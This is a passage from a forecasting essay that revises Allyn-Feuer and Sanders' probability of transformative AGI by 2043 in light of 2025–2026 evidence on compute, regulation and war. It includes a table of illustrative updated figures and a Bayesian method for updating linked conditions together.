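The evidence on chips and electricity supports raising the 46% estimate. Epoch AI reports that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, according to the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Suppose the world starts 2027 with the equivalent of 10 million H100s. Capacity would grow 11-fold in two more years at this rate. If growth then fell to 56% a year, the slower rate that 80,000 Hours thinks possible from 2029, capacity would reach the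 equivalent of about 54 billion H100s by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that running AGI for a tenth of the world's work would take the equivalent of 2 billion to 200 billion H100s, plus more for training.

Their 46% already assumed a race to build factories, so fast growth is only partly new information. That growth could also meet resistance. The State of AI Report notes that opposition to data centers became an issue in American election campaigns.

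The same opposition and the American government's order halting the deployment of a Claude model are both reasons to lower the 70% for regulation slightly. But the 70% already allowed for much more intervention once AGI existed, and intervention matters only if it causes a long delay. The condition also covers companies that choose to slow down, but a two-week pause by one company uses up about a quarter of one percent of the time left before 2043. Repeated industry-wide pauses, each lasting months, would be a better reason to change the figure.

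War needs a different sort of update, because each peaceful year removes some of the risk. The forecasters gave a 40% chance of a severe war over about 20 years. If that risk were spread evenly, the chance for the remaining 16 years would be 1 − 0.60^(16/20), or 34%, and the chance of avoiding derailment by war would rise from 70% to 75%. But they expected the danger to grow as AGI approached. If nearly all the risk falls in the last few years, the peace so far is almost no reason to raise the 70%. The talks between Trump and Xi are mildly encouraging and the disputes over chips mildly discouraging, so keeping the figure at 70% seems reasonable. The same goes for pandemics and depressions, where an even spread of the risk would raise the figures by only a point or two.

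The table gives an example of a question for each condition. The new figures are illustrative and aren't anybody's published forecast.

| Condition | Question for the end of 2030 | 2023 figure | Effect of the evidence | New figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Can AI run a small firm's accounts for a year without correction? | 60% | Raises | 75% |
| Fast learning | Can AI reach expert level in an unfamiliar job within a month? | 40% | Leaves | 40% |
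| Running cost | Does a day's professional work by AI cost under $200, including checking? | 16% | Raises | 26% |
| Robots | Have companies built 500,000 general-purpose robots in a year, at under $200,000 each? | 60% | Leaves | 60% |
| Chips and electricity | Is AI computing capacity at least 20 times its 2026 level? | 46% | Raises | 55% |
| No derailment by regulation | Has every major country allowed large training runs throughout? | 70% | Lowers slightly | 65% |
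| No delay caused by AI | Have companies kept developing AI despite warnings from AI itself? | 90% | Leaves | 90% |
| No derailment by war | Has Taiwan exported chips without a six-month interruption? | 70% | Leaves | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | Has no pandemic closed chip factories for six months? | 90% | Leaves | 90% |
| No derailment by depressions | Has investment in AI avoided a fall of more than half? | 95% | Leaves | 95% |
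| Total | | 0.4% | | 0.9% |

On these figures the chance has more than doubled, but the paper's title, which says that it is below 1%, would still be right.

### Updating the whole list

The 0.9% probably underestimates what the news implies, because it treats the conditions separately. Progress in mathematics bears directly on algorithms, but it also suggests that AI is easier to build than people thought, which would make the conditions on learning speed, running cost and robots more likely to be met too.

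A forecaster can allow for this shared cause, as in the earlier example of five linked conditions, by dividing the original 0.4% between two kinds of world. Suppose she had given a 10% chance to an "easy" world, where transformative AGI by 2043 was 3.1% likely, and a 90% chance to a "hard" one, where it was 0.1% likely. If the news of 2025 and 2026 was ten times as likely in the easy world, the chance that she lives in it rises from 10% to 53%, and her total becomes:

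0.53 × 3.1% + 0.47 × 0.1% = 1.7%

The inputs are invented, but the method updates every line at once and stops her from counting one piece of news as several independent discoveries.

When a condition is fully met, it is tempting to change that line to 100% and leave the rest. Whether this is right depends on the line. Suppose she learns only that the massive expansion of chips and electricity will happen by 2043. Changing the 46% to 100% gives 0.40% ÷ 0.46, or 0.87%. But the 46% was the chance of an expansion in a world that already had cheap AGI and capable robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the overall chance was substantially lower. If it was 20%, the correct total is:

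P(all conditions, given the expansion) = 0.40% ÷ 0.20 = 2.0%

The difference belongs in the estimates for the earlier conditions. Investors are more likely to pay for such an expansion if AGI works or is close, so their paying for it is evidence that the algorithms and the low running cost are more likely too.

The first line is an exception. All the other figures already assume that the algorithms exist by 2043, so if that is all she learns, changing the 60% to 100% gives the right total, 0.67%. In practice she would also learn when the algorithms were developed. If researchers had them in 2027, they would have 15 years left to make AGI cheaper, build factories and train it at a human pace if necessary. She might then raise fast learning to 75%, running cost to 35%, robots to 75%, and chips and electricity to 65%, for a total of 4.8%.

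That total leaves out how an early arrival would affect the disruption figures. The risks of regulation and war that come with AGI would have more years to cause a delay. If she lowers the chance of avoiding derailment to 60% for regulation and 65% for war, and the chance of avoiding a delay caused by AI to 85%, the total falls to 3.6%. That is still more than five times the 0.67% she would have got by changing only one line.
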